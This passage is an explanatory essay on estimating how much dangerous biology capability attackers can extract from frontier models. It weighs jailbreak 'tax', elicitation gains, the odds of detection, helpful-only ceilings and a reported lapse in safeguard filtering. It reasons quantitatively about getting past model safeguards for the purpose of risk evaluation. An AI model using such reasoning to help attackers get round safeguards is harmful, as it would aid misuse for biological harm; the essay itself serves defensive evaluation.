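The values of t and g must describe the same attacker. OpenAI achieved a gain of about 15% on long-form biology questions (from 62.5% to 71.5%) when it gave its helpful-only gpt-oss a web browser and further training. This required access to the weights, and someone with the weights faces no jailbreak tax, so the extractable score would be 0.60 × 1.15 = 69%. The browser alone brought a gain of about 7%. An attacker with that gain and a tax of 8% would get 59.1%, slightly less than the helpful-only score of 60%.

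The formula leaves out the chance that a jailbreak fails. If the production model answers 75% of the attacker's requests, the 63.5% falls to 47.6%. The formula also leaves out detection. An attacker with a 5% chance of losing access in each session has a 36% chance of completing 20 sessions (0.95²⁰), however good the answers are. New accounts and repeated attempts would raise both figures.

An average score can hide large differences between tasks. A model that scores 60% on average might succeed at one step of a project 90% of the time and at another only 30%. If the project needs both steps and they are independent, the chance of success is 27%. The jailbreak tax and the elicitation gain also vary by task, and they can affect each other. For example, longer reasoning can both raise g and lower t.

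### Use the score as a ceiling, or discount it?

A developer can use the helpful-only score as a provisional upper bound on what attackers can extract. The developer then doesn't need to estimate the jailbreak tax or revise the bound when a new jailbreak appears. This approach also follows Anthropic researchers' advice not to count on jailbreaks to weaken a frontier model. But outsiders could exceed the score if they are better at elicitation than the developer. To allow for this in the example, a cautious developer would use 69% instead of 60%, adding the elicitation gain without subtracting any jailbreak tax.

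For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran automated tests on several snapshots and a helpful-only version, then reported the highest score on each test as its estimate of the model's maximum ability. This avoids relying on a single version that may be damaged or outdated. It can slightly overstate ability, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, but it doesn't account for elicitation methods that Anthropic did not try.

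The main drawback of a ceiling is excessive caution. If the real tax is 40% and the limit for release is 50%, a developer using the ceiling would judge a model too dangerous even though attackers could extract only 41.4%. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations can amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. Legitimate users also suffer when developers block useful biology or security work.

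A developer can instead discount the score based on evidence. But in the same example, a developer who assumed a 40% tax when the real one was 8% would release a model from which attackers could extract 63.5%. The evidence therefore has to come from the same model, the same kind of task and the best jailbreak that skilled testers can find. The developer has to update it as attacks improve. The discount should apply only to attackers who have to go through the developer's service, not to someone who has stolen the weights.

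The safeguards also have to be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on an eleven-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. A red team's results on a protected model don't measure the risk from traffic that bypasses the protection.

The two policies suit different decisions. To decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, a developer can use the ceiling, with a margin for better elicitation. To decide whether those safeguards are sufficient, it has to count some of the protection they provide, or it could never release a model that would exceed the limit without them. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used helpful-only results to help judge what the model could do, then concluded that classifiers, access controls and other measures kept the catastrophic risk from known weapons "low but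 still not negligible." The second judgment is harder for outsiders to check because it depends on how long the safeguards delay attackers, how many attackers they catch, and how quickly Anthropic can respond when the safeguards fail.
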